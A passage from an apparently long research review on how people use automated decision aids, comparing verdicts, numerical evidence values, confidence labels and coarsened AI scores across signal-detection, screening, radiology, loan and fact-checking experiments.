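Participants didn't use even the verdict well, so perfect use is a demanding standard for them. In the worked example, moving the criterion half as far as it should move gives a joint d′ of 2.95, and giving the full evidence value half its proper weight gives 3.40. If participants had underused the value as much as they underused the verdict, their d′ should still have been about 0.45 higher with the value than with the verdict. That difference is well outside the interval.

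The averages can't establish that people disregarded the number entirely, as Bartlett and McCarley plausibly suggest. Someone who gives the value a quarter of its proper weight reaches a joint d′ of 2.93, almost exactly the same as someone who uses only the verdict and moves their criterion half as far as they should.

The first person would overrule "Orange 0.20" on a slight impression of blue, but would need a strong one to overrule "Orange 2.90". The second would treat both messages alike. Bartlett and McCarley compared people's answers after "orange" and after "blue", but not after high and low numbers. They also assumed, in all four models they fitted, that people use only the verdict.

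Even a crude use of the number would have reduced errors. Bartlett and McCarley describe a simple rule in which people follow the aid when its number is fairly high and otherwise rely on their own judgement. With a cut-off at 0.5, this rule gives the person in the worked example a joint d′ of 3.41 and 44 errors per 1,000 cases, compared with 51 for someone who uses the verdict perfectly. The rule requires no weighting, but a participant would have had to discover a suitable cut-off, and only about 14 messages in 100 had a number below 0.5.

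### The same evidence in other units

A person who sees "Orange 1.22" may not know whether 1.22 is a lot. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) tested whether more familiar units would help. They again used blue and orange images, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. In the first two experiments, the verdict came with a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In the third, the aid expressed its confidence either in words alone or in words combined with a visual and spatial cue.

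People's sensitivity was similar in every format, and it again matched some of the least efficient benchmarks. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, give 39:1 as an example of the likelihood ratios and describe the confidence ratings as percentages. For an aid with a d′ of 3 and equally common colours, the three numerical formats express the same information:

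| Raw value | Likelihood ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.8:1 | 65% |
| 1.22 | 39:1 | 97.5% |
| 2.14 | 614:1 | 99.8% |

This makes it unlikely that an unfamiliar scale caused the poor results in the 2017 experiments. A person who reads "97.5%" doesn't need to know how the aid's values are distributed or how sensitive the aid is, but they still have to compare the figure with their own impression of the image, which has no number.

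Bartlett and McCarley conclude that changing the format of an aid is unlikely to improve people's use of it dramatically. Their caution is appropriate, because similar averages could hide a small benefit. Every format in the 2019 experiments included the verdict, so the experiments compare ways of adding detail to a verdict.

### People can use confidence without benefiting from it

In a study by Tatasciore and colleagues, people did respond to an aid's confidence, although their average sensitivity didn't improve. The 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission, based on travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover the vehicle. A program recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, its recommendations were also labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 60% and 90%.

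The labels turned the recommendation into a graded report. Students' d′, which measures how well they told right recommendations from wrong ones, was 1.98 with the labels and 1.99 without them. Their average time and reported workload didn't differ reliably either.

Yet the students who saw the labels used them:

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 87% | 91% |
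| Wrong recommendations rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Criterion for accepting the recommendation | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

Students accepted confident recommendations more readily, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Their criterion shifted by 0.30 between the two labels. In training, students working alone had chosen the right vehicle about 83% of the time. For people that accurate, whose errors were independent of the program's, the ideal shift would have been about 0.9, roughly three times the students' actual shift.

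The overall averages don't show this behaviour. The same could be true of the orange and blue images, for which nobody has reported how people responded to high and low numbers.

The labels could not have helped much. Under the same assumptions, an ideal user would have gained just under 0.2 in d′ from them. The measured difference between the groups is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, so the experiment can't rule out even that full benefit.

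Displaying how the program had calculated its scores did help, raising d′ from 1.81 to 2.15. Students could then see, for example, that the program had left out the effect of rain, whereas from "somewhat confident" they could tell only that something might be wrong.

### When the aid reads the same instruments

Two experiments on identifying military contacts found clearer benefits. In *Numerical versus graphical aids for decision-making in a multi-cue signal identification task* (Szulc and Fletcher, 2024), 30 people judged signals from three gauges whose readings changed over time. An aid combined the readings with the base rate in the statistically best way and showed the result as a number or a graphic. Each person worked with both versions and without an aid.

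Both versions raised sensitivity and trust and reduced workload. People answered faster with the graphical version than without an aid, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Szulc and Fletcher suggest that graphical aids may speed up responses because their suggestions are easier to notice.

The experiment didn't test an aid that gave only a verdict, so it can't show whether the numbers or graphics helped more than a verdict alone would have.

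In the dot experiments, the chemical test gave participants new information, which they had to combine with what they saw. Szulc and Fletcher's aid instead used gauges that participants could already see, and it combined their readings as well as possible. Participants had nothing to add, so the ideal strategy was to follow the aid.

*Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement* (2024) describes a similar task, in which some types of contact were more common than others. The aid moved people's criteria closer to the best ones and helped them combine readings that changed over time. They still fell short of ideal performance, which they could have reached by always following the aid. These experiments suggest that an aid's calculations can help people with base rates and changing readings, but they leave it largely unclear whether people can combine an aid's evidence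 value with independent evidence of their own.

### Letting people ask for the evidence

In the dot experiments, participants always received the aid's report. In *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty*, Ben Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer (2025) let participants decide on each trial whether to request it. They classified ambiguous stimuli with one of three types of report: a binary report shown separately from the stimulus, a likelihood shown separately, or a likelihood built into the display of the stimulus.

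Sensitivity was highest when the aid reported a likelihood that was integrated with the stimulus. When the report was separate from the stimulus, a likelihood led to lower sensitivity than a binary report, although it contained more information, because people asked for it less often. They asked for help most often when the stimulus was very uncertain, the aid was very sensitive or its report was integrated with the stimulus.

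This is the most encouraging result for sharing more of an aid's evidence, and it comes from a task in which people also had their own evidence. An earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, *Selective access to decision support as a function of event uncertainty* (Ben-Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer, 2023), describes an online comparison of the same three designs, with 171 participants and aids of high or low reliability. Display type affected both performance and trust.

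However, none of the three designs integrated a binary report with the stimulus. People may have done better with the integrated likelihood because it was more informative, because it was easier to take in, or because they asked for it more often. A binary mark in the same place might also have had the last two advantages, so the experiment needed it as a fourth condition to separate the effect of the extra information from the effect of the layout.

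The poor result for the separate likelihood is also hard to compare with the 2017 experiments. People can't use a report they haven't requested, so a lower score needn't mean they misunderstood it. The result still matters in practice, because operators may well ignore a display if they can. Ben Yaakov and colleagues recommend a binary report when a designer can't integrate the likelihood with the raw stimulus.

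### What remains untested

Bartlett and McCarley's remark no longer holds for a numerical evidence value shown with a verdict, because they tested that combination in 2017 and again in 2019. But no study seems to have directly compared a verdict with a number shown alone when operators judge one case at a time. Cunningham and colleagues showed people coloured rings without verdicts, but people could compare six of them side by side.

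Removing the words "orange" and "blue" from the dot experiments would not fill this gap. Half of the samples were orange and both kinds of error counted equally, so the best cut-off for the aid alone was zero. A participant who saw "+2.14" would still know that it indicated orange. When signals are rare, a positive value doesn't always mean "yes". The checkpoint bag that scores 1.3, for example, has only a 2% chance of containing an explosive. A screener given only the number would have to decide whether it justified a search.

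Bartlett's (2018) thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, covers the dot experiments and a follow-up with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's sensitivity, but the 60% aid did not. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, by Bartlett and McCarley, also reports this. The 60% aid has a d′ of only about 0.5, so even optimal weighting would raise the d′ of a person in the worked example by less than 0.1. The follow-up varied the aid's accuracy, whereas Ben-Yaakov and colleagues varied both reliability and the type of report.

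Most of the evidence comes from students or other people without professional experience. Experienced operators might understand an aid's numbers better or have less use for the aid. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a diagnostic aid improved the performance of novices but not that of certified screeners, who were already much better at the task. The difference in benefit between the groups was not quite significant (p = .06), and the experiment didn't compare a verdict with an evidence value.

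An experiment with professional pilots may come closest to giving operators the evidence value itself. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave some pilots a continually updated graph of an aid's confidence in its advice about ice on the aircraft, while others knew only the aid's overall reliability. Pilots with the graph were less likely to follow the aid uncritically, but many always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. Both groups received advice, so this experiment doesn't test evidence without a verdict either.

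Participants in the dot experiments also had little chance to learn what the numbers meant. Including practice, each person in Experiments 1 and 3 judged 150 images with the aid. About 20 of the aid's 150 messages would have had a number below 0.5, and six or seven of those 20 would have been wrong. An operator who used the same aid every day could see far more of these weak messages and learn how often to trust them, if someone told them which were wrong. Checkpoint screeners can get that feedback on the simulated explosives that the airport inserts, but not on a real one that they let through.

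Participants in the numerical tests described here also had no second task. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence information may help more when people are busy, because they have less time to check the advice. The chemical-plant experiments give some support for this with graded alarms. Given a number, a busy operator might act at once when it is high, or might read only the verdict because that is quicker. We can't tell from these tests which is more likely.

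## Why do people make so little use of an aid's evidence?

A better report helps only if the person acts on it. The people sorting dots would have done better by just copying the aid's plain verdict, so adding a number to it had little chance of helping. Whether a more detailed report could help other operators depends on which step of using the aid goes wrong.

### Good aids lose the most

Bartlett and McCarley tested this with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, and compared people's sensitivity with the best they could have achieved. People came close to the optimum with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the 96% aid. Doing well with the 60% aid took no skill, because the best policy with a nearly useless aid is to mostly ignore it, and people who underuse every aid will do that anyway.

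The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three ways of using a verdict. The figures are for the person in the worked example, who is right 84.1% of the time when working alone.

| Aid alone | Best use of the verdict | Criterion moved half as far as it should be | Coin flip in every dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 72.1% |
| 85% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 84.6% |
| 96% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 90.1% |

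People who move their criterion only half as far as they should lose almost no accuracy with the weakest aid and nearly two percentage points with the strongest. The last column shows that anyone who gave in to the 60% aid in half of their disputes would do much worse than someone working alone. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did about as well as possible with that aid, so people can't be deferring to every aid at the same fixed rate and must take some account of its quality.

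*Leaving money on the table* (2026) tested 127 people on a similar detection task, varying the task's difficulty as well as the aid's reliability. Performance with the aid was always below the optimum, and furthest below it when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

People who do worst on hard tasks seem not to rely on the aid much more when their own evidence gets worse. Suppose an aid is right 93% of the time and a person with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time alone. That person's criterion should move by 2.64 after each verdict, twice as far as that of a person with a d′ of 2. If both people moved their criterion half as far as they should, both would lose about two percentage points of accuracy. If both moved it by 0.66, the one with the harder task would lose more than eight. Moving the criterion a fixed fraction of the right distance therefore probably doesn't fully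 explain why these people do worst on hard tasks.

People made even poorer use of an aid in a task closer to real work. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of bags, with an aid that was right 93% of the time and gave its verdict as text. Their performance came closest to the coin flip, the least efficient of the benchmarks. Performance was similar across three experiments that varied the timing of the verdict, the certainty of the target and the share of bags with a knife.

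The form of the message may have contributed. If someone reads that a bag contains a knife but can't find one in the image, they seem to have proof that the aid is wrong, although they may have overlooked the knife. Looking at a square of coloured dots gives no such apparent proof. A box around the suspected knife might have prevented some of these mistakes.

### Small shifts and ignored verdicts

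The 2017 dot experiments could not show whether people move their criterion too little on every trial or follow the aid on some trials and ignore it on the rest.

*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) compared these explanations in two experiments. Participants saw numerical readings and judged whether each came from a signal or from noise. The average readings for signal and noise differed between groups, which made the task easier for some than for others. Neither explanation is sufficient alone, because the best-fitting model was a mixture in which people choose at random on each trial between moving their criterion and the all-or-nothing strategy of deferring to the aid or not.

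A finer report can't help on a trial where the person ignores the aid. By the earlier calculations, a person who merely gives the aid too little weight should still gain a good deal from its evidence value, but the dot experiments found no such gain.

Suppose the person in the worked example ignored the aid on half of all trials and used it perfectly on the others. They would be right 89.5% of the time with the verdict and 90.3% with the full value. The difference in d′ would be less than 0.1, far too small for those experiments to detect. The participants in them were right about 90% of the time with either report.

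The same assumption fits the other results. A person who ignores half the reports loses almost nothing with a 60% aid, and loses most when the aid is good and the task is hard. Frequent inattention could explain both why people used verdicts poorly and why the number didn't help them, even if they understood it perfectly. But this is only a calculation, and the participants' criteria and the mixture model both suggest that people also shifted their criteria too little when they did attend.

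### Why would anyone ignore a good aid?

Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people were saving effort. To use the number, people had to read it on every trial, remember it and compare it with their impression of the image, whereas they could answer using the word "orange" alone. If this explanation is right, people should use the number more when doing so takes less effort or when more is at stake.

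The experiment with points was a weak test of higher stakes. The aid's benefit was 0.10 larger in d′ with points than without them (95% interval −0.27 to 0.47). Everyone received ten Australian dollars whatever their score. Using the number perfectly instead of the verdict would have added only about 15 points out of a possible 500 in each block of 100 images, so participants had little incentive to read more than the verdict.

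Making the number easier to use has better support. Ben Yaakov and colleagues found that sensitivity was highest when a likelihood was part of the stimulus display, though the layout alone may explain this.

Another possibility is that people can't interpret the number. To combine it ideally with their own impression, participants would have needed to know how their impressions varied for orange and blue images, how the aid's values varied, and how much better the aid was than they were. They would then have had to calculate a weighted average. Familiar units remove the need to know how the aid's values vary, but Bartlett and McCarley found no improvement with them in 2019. The averaging shouldn't be the obstacle either, because in theory very rough weights work almost as well as the best ones.

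The remaining possible explanation is that people misjudge their own ability. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) says operators may disuse automation because they misjudge its value or the value of doing the job by hand. For misjudgement to explain a criterion shift half the proper size in the worked example, a person would have to believe that the aid was correct 79% of the time instead of 93%, or that their own d′ was 4 instead of 2. People with a d′ of 4 are right about 98% of the time. Participants learned after every image whether they were right, so they could hardly have believed they were that good.

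It is easier to see why people might underrate the aid. The person and the aid disagree on about 20 images in 100, and the aid is right in only 73% of those disagreements. Someone who judges the aid by those cases will think it much less than 93% accurate. If people do judge it this way, an evidence value should help them, because many of the aid's wrong verdicts in those cases would come with low values.

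### Radiologists and error rates

Professionals also struggle with the figures that describe an aid. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, tested 28 radiologists at two annual radiology meetings. CAD, or computer-aided detection, is software that looks for signs of disease in medical images. The radiologists saw the share of patients with breast cancer, the software's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and its verdict on one patient, but no mammograms. They then moved a slider to show how likely they thought that patient was to have cancer.

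The chance of cancer after a positive verdict depends on how many patients have cancer. If 0.5% of patients have it and the software has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a positive verdict means a 9% chance of cancer. If 5% of patients have it, the same verdict means a 50% chance. Yet the share of patients with cancer had no statistically reliable effect on the radiologists' answers. Their estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high, even though the figures appeared both as decimals and as frequencies such as "5 in 1000", which many people find easier.

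Participants took the false-alarm rate into account after a positive verdict but not after a negative one. This was a sensible shortcut, since the true chance of cancer after a negative verdict was never above 5% in this experiment. Their overestimates were harder to defend, because they gave cancer some chance after a negative verdict even when the software had a hit rate of 100% and such a verdict ruled cancer out.

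In a second experiment, 25 people without medical training overestimated by 37 points on average. They also recalled 83% of patients for more tests after a positive verdict and 38% after a negative one. They often recalled patients who could not have had cancer.

Branch and colleagues' participants gave the aid's verdict too much weight. They had no image of their own to compare with it, and because the disease was rare, a positive verdict was weaker evidence than it seemed. The people sorting dots gave the aid's verdict too little weight, but they had evidence of their own and both colours were equally common, so the two results don't conflict.

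For rare events, a raw evidence value would be as hard to interpret as these error rates. The radiologists spent about 40 seconds on each estimate and had no other task, so a screener with a few seconds per bag is unlikely to do better. Branch and colleagues suggest training and a display that states the probability of cancer for each mammogram, but they tested neither.

### What two people have that an aid lacks

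People can combine uncertain evidence well with each other. In an experiment by Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (*Optimally interacting minds*, 2010), two people on separate screens saw the same two displays of six striped patches, each for 85 milliseconds (*Joint perceptual decision-making*). One patch in one of the displays had slightly stronger contrast, and each person had to say which display it was in. If their answers differed, they talked for as long as they liked and agreed on one.

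Pairs with similar eyesight outperformed their better member, even when nobody told them which answers were right. When one member saw much better than the other, the pair did worse than the better-sighted member alone.

Equal weighting predicts this pattern. Bartlett and McCarley took the rule from Sorkin, Hays and West's (2001) work on group decisions. A pair that follows it does better than its better member only if the two are not too unequal in ability, and the people and the aid in the dot task were well within that limit. A mismatch in ability therefore can't explain why people gained so little from the aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that people working with an aid of this quality were much less efficient than pairs of people, although the aid gave an estimate of its certainty with every verdict.

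The pairs may not have needed to talk. The Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* notes that taking the more confident person's answer produces the same benefit. *Does interaction matter?* tested this rule and found it just as accurate as discussion when the two people were about equally reliable. When one person was more reliable, discussion was more accurate, because people took into account how far they could trust each other's confidence.

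Following the more confident source requires no calculation, and it is as good as optimal weighting if signals and noise are equally common, both errors are equally bad and both sources express their confidence on the same accurate scale. Under optimal weighting, the person adds the log likelihood ratios from their own evidence and the aid's, then answers according to the sign of the sum. The ratio with the larger absolute value, which comes from the more confident source, always decides that sign. For instance, if the person's evidence contributes −2 and the aid's contributes 0.6, the sum is negative and the answer is "noise".

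The difficult part is establishing a common scale for confidence. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* cites many studies in which the same expression of confidence, in words or numbers, meant very different things to different people. Yet people who make decisions together come to agree on what these expressions mean. If one partner says "fairly sure" too often, the other can learn to discount it, and the first can become more careful.

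An aid's scale is fixed, so "Orange 2.14" means the same on the last trial as on the first. That consistency should help, but it leaves all the adapting to the person. Participants in the dot task never had to put their own impression into a number, so they may not have known whether a feeling that the image looked blue meant they were 60% or 99% sure. Expressing the aid's value in better units doesn't solve that problem, which may be why the 2019 formats failed.

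Bahrami's pairs also had to deal with their disagreements. Each partner committed to an answer, and the experiment then moved on if they agreed and paused if they didn't. In the dot task, people saw the aid's value before answering and could disagree with it without noticing or giving a reason. A fair comparison would have people answer first, see the aid's value only after a disagreement, and then decide again.

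### Telling operators what an alert is worth

Operators who can't work out a predictive value could be given it. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) tested this in *Not all information is equal*, with 60 students in a simulated drone mission. The students kept a drifting circle on a crosshair and looked for people in sets of four photographs, with help from a threat detector. They could see only one task's display at a time, and each switch took half a second.

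Thirty percent of the sets contained a threat. Each student did 50 trials with a detector whose sensitivity (d′) was 1.5 and 50 with one whose d′ was 3. One group learned the predictive values of an alarm and of silence, another the detector's overall accuracy, and a third its hit rate and correct-rejection rate. During training, the students practised calculating their group's figures from an example.

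| Figures the students knew | Silent trials left unchecked (weaker detector) | Silent trials left unchecked (better detector) | Average score per trial, out of 15 (weaker) | Average score per trial, out of 15 (better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

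When the weaker detector stayed silent, it was right 92% of the time, and the better one was right 97% of the time. Students who knew this left the photographs unchecked far more often. If one silent trial isn't worth checking, none of them is. Du and colleagues instead treat 92% and 97% as the ideal shares of silent trials to leave unchecked, which is probability matching again.

The higher scores came from the tracking task. The groups did not differ reliably in how accurately they detected threats, or in how often they reported a threat after an alarm without looking. All the groups checked alarms more often than Du and colleagues thought worthwhile, and some participants said they found tracking boring and preferred looking at the photographs. Predictive values therefore helped people decide when to look, much as graded alarms did in the chemical plant, but did not make them better at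 judging what they saw.

The students who knew only the aid's overall accuracy scored about as well as those who knew its predictive values, so the clearest lesson is to avoid giving people hit rates and correct-rejection rates. The comparison was a little unfair to the students who got those rates, because they also needed to know how common threats were and nobody told them. The study also didn't test a group that received no figures.

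Predictive values also have a practical weakness, because they change with the base rate. If one in a hundred sets of photographs contained a threat, about 8% of the better detector's alarms would be true, instead of 78%. An operator who moved from a training site to a post where threats are rare would need a new predictive value.

Studies that Du and colleagues review also give mixed results for showing likelihoods. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) found that people were better at telling friendly soldiers from hostile ones when the likelihood display was integrated with the rest of the task than when it was separate. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) put rings on simulated sonar returns to show how likely a target was, but the rings did not seem to help people tell targets from noise.

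### Practice and feedback

Practice seems an obvious remedy, but the people in the dot task still moved their criterion too little after 50 practice images with feedback.

Participants most needed to know how often they were wrong when they overruled the aid, but the feedback did not show this. They saw "Incorrect!" after a wrong answer and had to remember how often that happened when they had overruled the aid. A running count of those cases would solve this. In 100 images, someone like the person in the worked example disagrees with the aid about 20 times and is right in five or six of those cases. Seeing the count might teach them to defer to the aid more often. It would be less useful for learning what the numbers mean, because each range of values would contain only a few disagreements.

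Feedback on simulated explosives could lead checkpoint screeners to trust an alarm too much, because the simulations make explosives seem far more common than they are.

### Letting a formula combine the judgements

People may be able to supply good evidence even if they can't combine it with the aid's. A formula can do that part. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used logistic regression, which in its simplest form for a choice between two answers works like this:

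log odds of the first answer = w₁ × person's signed confidence + w₂ × machine's signed confidence

Confidence counts as positive if the source favors the first answer and negative if it favors the second. The formula adds up the weighted confidences, as optimal weighting does, but its weights are estimated from past cases with known answers. If a person tends to be overconfident, their confidence can get a smaller weight.

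In one test, 171 neuroscientists saw two versions of a published study's summary, one with altered results. They chose the one they thought was real and rated their confidence. Three language models from the Llama 2 family did the same task and were more accurate than the experts. Adding a human judgement still improved every combination of models. When the researchers left out the confidence ratings, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

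A second test used noisy photographs of objects. Adding a person helped again, but confidence made no difference to teams of people and machines. So whether sharing confidence is worthwhile depends on the task, even when a formula combines the judgments.

The formula also did better than an older statistical method on the neuroscience summaries. Yáñez and colleagues suggest that the older method may have lost accuracy because it sorts continuous confidence into categories. If so, this is weak evidence that an unrounded value helps a recipient that can weigh it properly. The comparison covered only three teams, and the methods differed in other ways.

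The formula works only if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones and the person and the machine tend to make different mistakes. Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were only somewhat better than the experts, because a person can add little to a much better machine. Language models have improved a lot since Llama 2, so adding a person's judgment may no longer help on this task. A formula for a checkpoint would also need many cases with known answers, and would have to learn its weights almost entirely from simulated explosives.

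Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a simpler rule that needs no training data. A person and an AI system judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. Berger and colleagues simulated this rule with more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy and faked videos. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. In some datasets, people had seen the AI's confidence or a probability as well as its verdict.

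When the AI disagreed with people, they mostly kept their first answer. They switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad only slightly. The second person, who had no first answer to defend, agreed with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong.

These pooled figures also suggest that the second person added little to the AI. The AI was right in 21 of every 34 disputes, and the second person would have been right in about the same number. Always siding with the AI would therefore have worked equally well on average, though the combined rule beat the AI alone in some of the data. The rule also did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons about fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance.

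The rule required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data. A clinic might accept that for skin lesions, but a checkpoint that screens every bag could hardly staff it.

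## Can withholding detail lead to better decisions?

The remedies above either help people use an aid's report better or let a formula or a second person make the decision. Some economists instead propose adapting the report to its readers. If people misread probabilities predictably, a designer may be able to choose categories that lead to better decisions than the exact probability would.

*Coarsening* means deliberately reporting an aid's continuous output as categories. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) work out where to put the thresholds between categories. Their example is a loan specialist who reads an application, sees a report from an AI system that predicts repayment, and then approves or refuses the loan.

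### How a category can correct a bias

The designer in their model knows the AI's score for each applicant but usually doesn't know what the specialist makes of the application. Before any cases arrive, the designer chooses a rule for turning scores into messages and tells the specialist the rule. Both want the same outcome, but the specialist may weigh the evidence wrongly. An ideal user does best with the full score, as in the earlier calculations. For anyone else, the designer can send the same message for scores that would lead to the wrong decision as for some that would lead to the right one.

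A formula by the economist David Grether describes the most familiar biases:

perceived log odds = log odds from the person's own evidence + α × log likelihood ratio of the AI's score

An ideal user has an α of 1. A person with a lower α gives the AI too little weight, a form of disuse that economists call *automation neglect*. A person with a higher α gives it too much, which is *automation bias*.

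Suppose a specialist has an α of ½, and a bad loan and a wrongly refused one are equally costly mistakes. After reading a certain kind of application, the specialist correctly puts the odds of repayment at 2 to 5, a 29% chance. The AI then gives one of four scores. A score with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise the odds to 8 to 5, a 62% chance. Because α is ½, the specialist treats the 4 as its square root, 2, and arrives at 44%.

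| Likelihood ratio of the AI's score | Share of these applications | True chance of repayment | Specialist's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17% | 91% | 67% |
| 4 | 17% | 62% | 44% |
| 1/4 | 28% | 9% | 17% |
| 1/25 | 38% | 2% | 7% |

If the specialist sees the scores, they approve only the applicants in the top row and are right about 85% of the time. If the designer instead sets a single threshold between 1/4 and 4, the specialist sees only "above" or "below". The model assumes that people average their estimates over the scores a message could stand for. The top two scores are equally common, so the average estimate for "above" is 56%, and the specialist approves both groups. Accuracy rises to 89%, the highest possible with these scores.

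A badly placed threshold can lower accuracy. If the threshold is between 1/25 and 1/4, "above" averages only 38%, so the specialist refuses everyone and accuracy falls to 71%. If it is between 4 and 25, the specialist makes the same decisions as with the scores.

The right threshold also depends on how strong the bias is. With an α of one-third, "above" at the middle threshold would average 46%, and the specialist would ignore it. The designer would have to raise the threshold so that strong scores made up more of the "above" category.

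These messages remain truthful. An applicant's score is reported as "above" only if it exceeds a threshold the specialist knows, although the specialist doesn't learn by how much.

But a single threshold can't suit every application. If the specialist's own reading puts the odds at 1 to 10, only the top score justifies approval, and "above" also covers lower scores. In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) states that, in general, merging scores into categories achieves the best possible result only if every category leads the biased reader to the right action and the merging loses nothing of value. Braghieri also finds that biased reading is hardest to correct in the decisions where information is most valuable.

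Designers rarely know what the specialist thinks of each application, so Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend a simple approximation. They set the threshold where someone who had only the AI's score would switch from refusing to approving. If refusing a loan that would be repaid is as bad as approving one that wouldn't, the threshold is a 50% chance of repayment. The approximation works well if a small change in the threshold would barely affect who follows the message, and if the cases in which people follow it resemble the rest.

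### The loan experiment

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this threshold with 149 loan specialists in the United States, who had 12 years of experience on average. The specialists judged simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, whose records showed whether each borrower had repaid on time. They earned ten cents for every correct decision.

Each specialist judged ten applications in each of five conditions. In one, they saw only the application. In another, they also saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, given as a score from 0 to 100. In the other three, they instead saw whether that score was above or below 30, 50 or 70 (one threshold per condition), in a message such as "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50".

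| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and full score | 69.8% |
| Application and message with threshold at 30 | 68.8% |
| Application and message with threshold at 50 | 73.8% |
| Application and message with threshold at 70 | 66.6% |

Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and unaided specialists did little better. Seeing the full score didn't reliably improve their accuracy. Specialists were right more often with the message that had a threshold at 50 than with the full score, by 4.0 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.7 to 7.3). The difference was 2.9 points after Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for the difficulty of the applications. Decisions took some 46 seconds, and specialists were about three seconds faster with this message than with the score.

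Their decisions followed the pattern in the worked example. When they saw the full score, they relied too much on their own reading of the application. With the threshold at 50, they mostly followed the message when their own estimate of the chance of repayment was between about 40% and 90%. Most of the gain came from approving good applicants they would otherwise have refused.

It is less clear that automation neglect was the cause. Dreyfuss and Hoong measured each specialist's biases separately but describe the results inconsistently. They write in the introduction that specialists with more automation neglect used the AI less effectively, but in the results section that these specialists benefited more from it.

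The thresholds at 30 and 70 were five and seven points worse, respectively, than the one at 50, and no better than having no AI. So rounding alone didn't help. In the chemical plant, too, one well-placed threshold did at least as well as several levels.

This is direct evidence on whether people need the full value. It also covers a case the dot experiments left out, in which people see a number without a verdict. The number was a probability that already included the base rate, so it should have been easier to use than a raw evidence value.

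But the specialists had no useful information of their own. The AI had access to everything in the application and more, and always following it would have been right 82% of the time. Under those conditions, any report that makes people follow the AI more often will improve their decisions. A screener, by contrast, may see a detonator that the software has missed, and so needs to know when to overrule it.

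Besides hiding the exact score, the message at 50 gave the specialist a "yes" or "no", which the score alone did not. Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test a message with both the answer and the score, such as "Yes, 62". If the "yes" or "no" helped specialists, they might have done just as well with the number beside it, as people did in the dot experiments.

### When to disclose, pool or automate

Dreyfuss and Hoong start from a model of biased judgement. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky instead measure how people respond and use those measurements to derive the best report.

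The AI gives each statement a probability x of being true. The probability is *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, 70% of the statements with an x of 0.7 are true. V(x) is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. To estimate it, a designer shows people x for many statements and records how often they are right at each value.

The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Where V(x) is lower than that, people make the AI's answer worse, so the designer should automate the decision if the rules allow. Where V(x) is higher, a person should decide.

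The shape of the curve then indicates what to tell that person. Merging two values of x leaves the person with their average. In the fact-checking experiment described below, people were right about 73% of the time when x was 0.24 and 79% when it was 0.81, or 76% on average. If the AI merged equal numbers of these cases, people would see 0.525, where they were right only about 63% of the time. It is better to disclose both values here because the curve lies below the straight line between the two points. If it lay above that line, people would do better with the merged report, and the designer should pool the cases.

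Withholding detail could improve decisions if people stop looking for themselves whenever the AI seems confident, because hiding its confidence might keep them looking. It could also help if people under-react most to the AI's most extreme values.

The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the x a person sees, whatever mixture of cases produced it. Dreyfuss and Hoong object that this fails when the person and the AI share information, as they did in the loan experiment. Suppose both have the same evidence. If x is 0.5 because a case is equally likely to be true or false, the person can only guess. But an x of 0.5 could also come from merging cases that are certainly true with cases that are certainly false, and the person would already know the answer to each of those.

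### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people in the United States judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access, but participants could search the web. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, had a chance of winning a further prize, and learned the correct answer after each statement.

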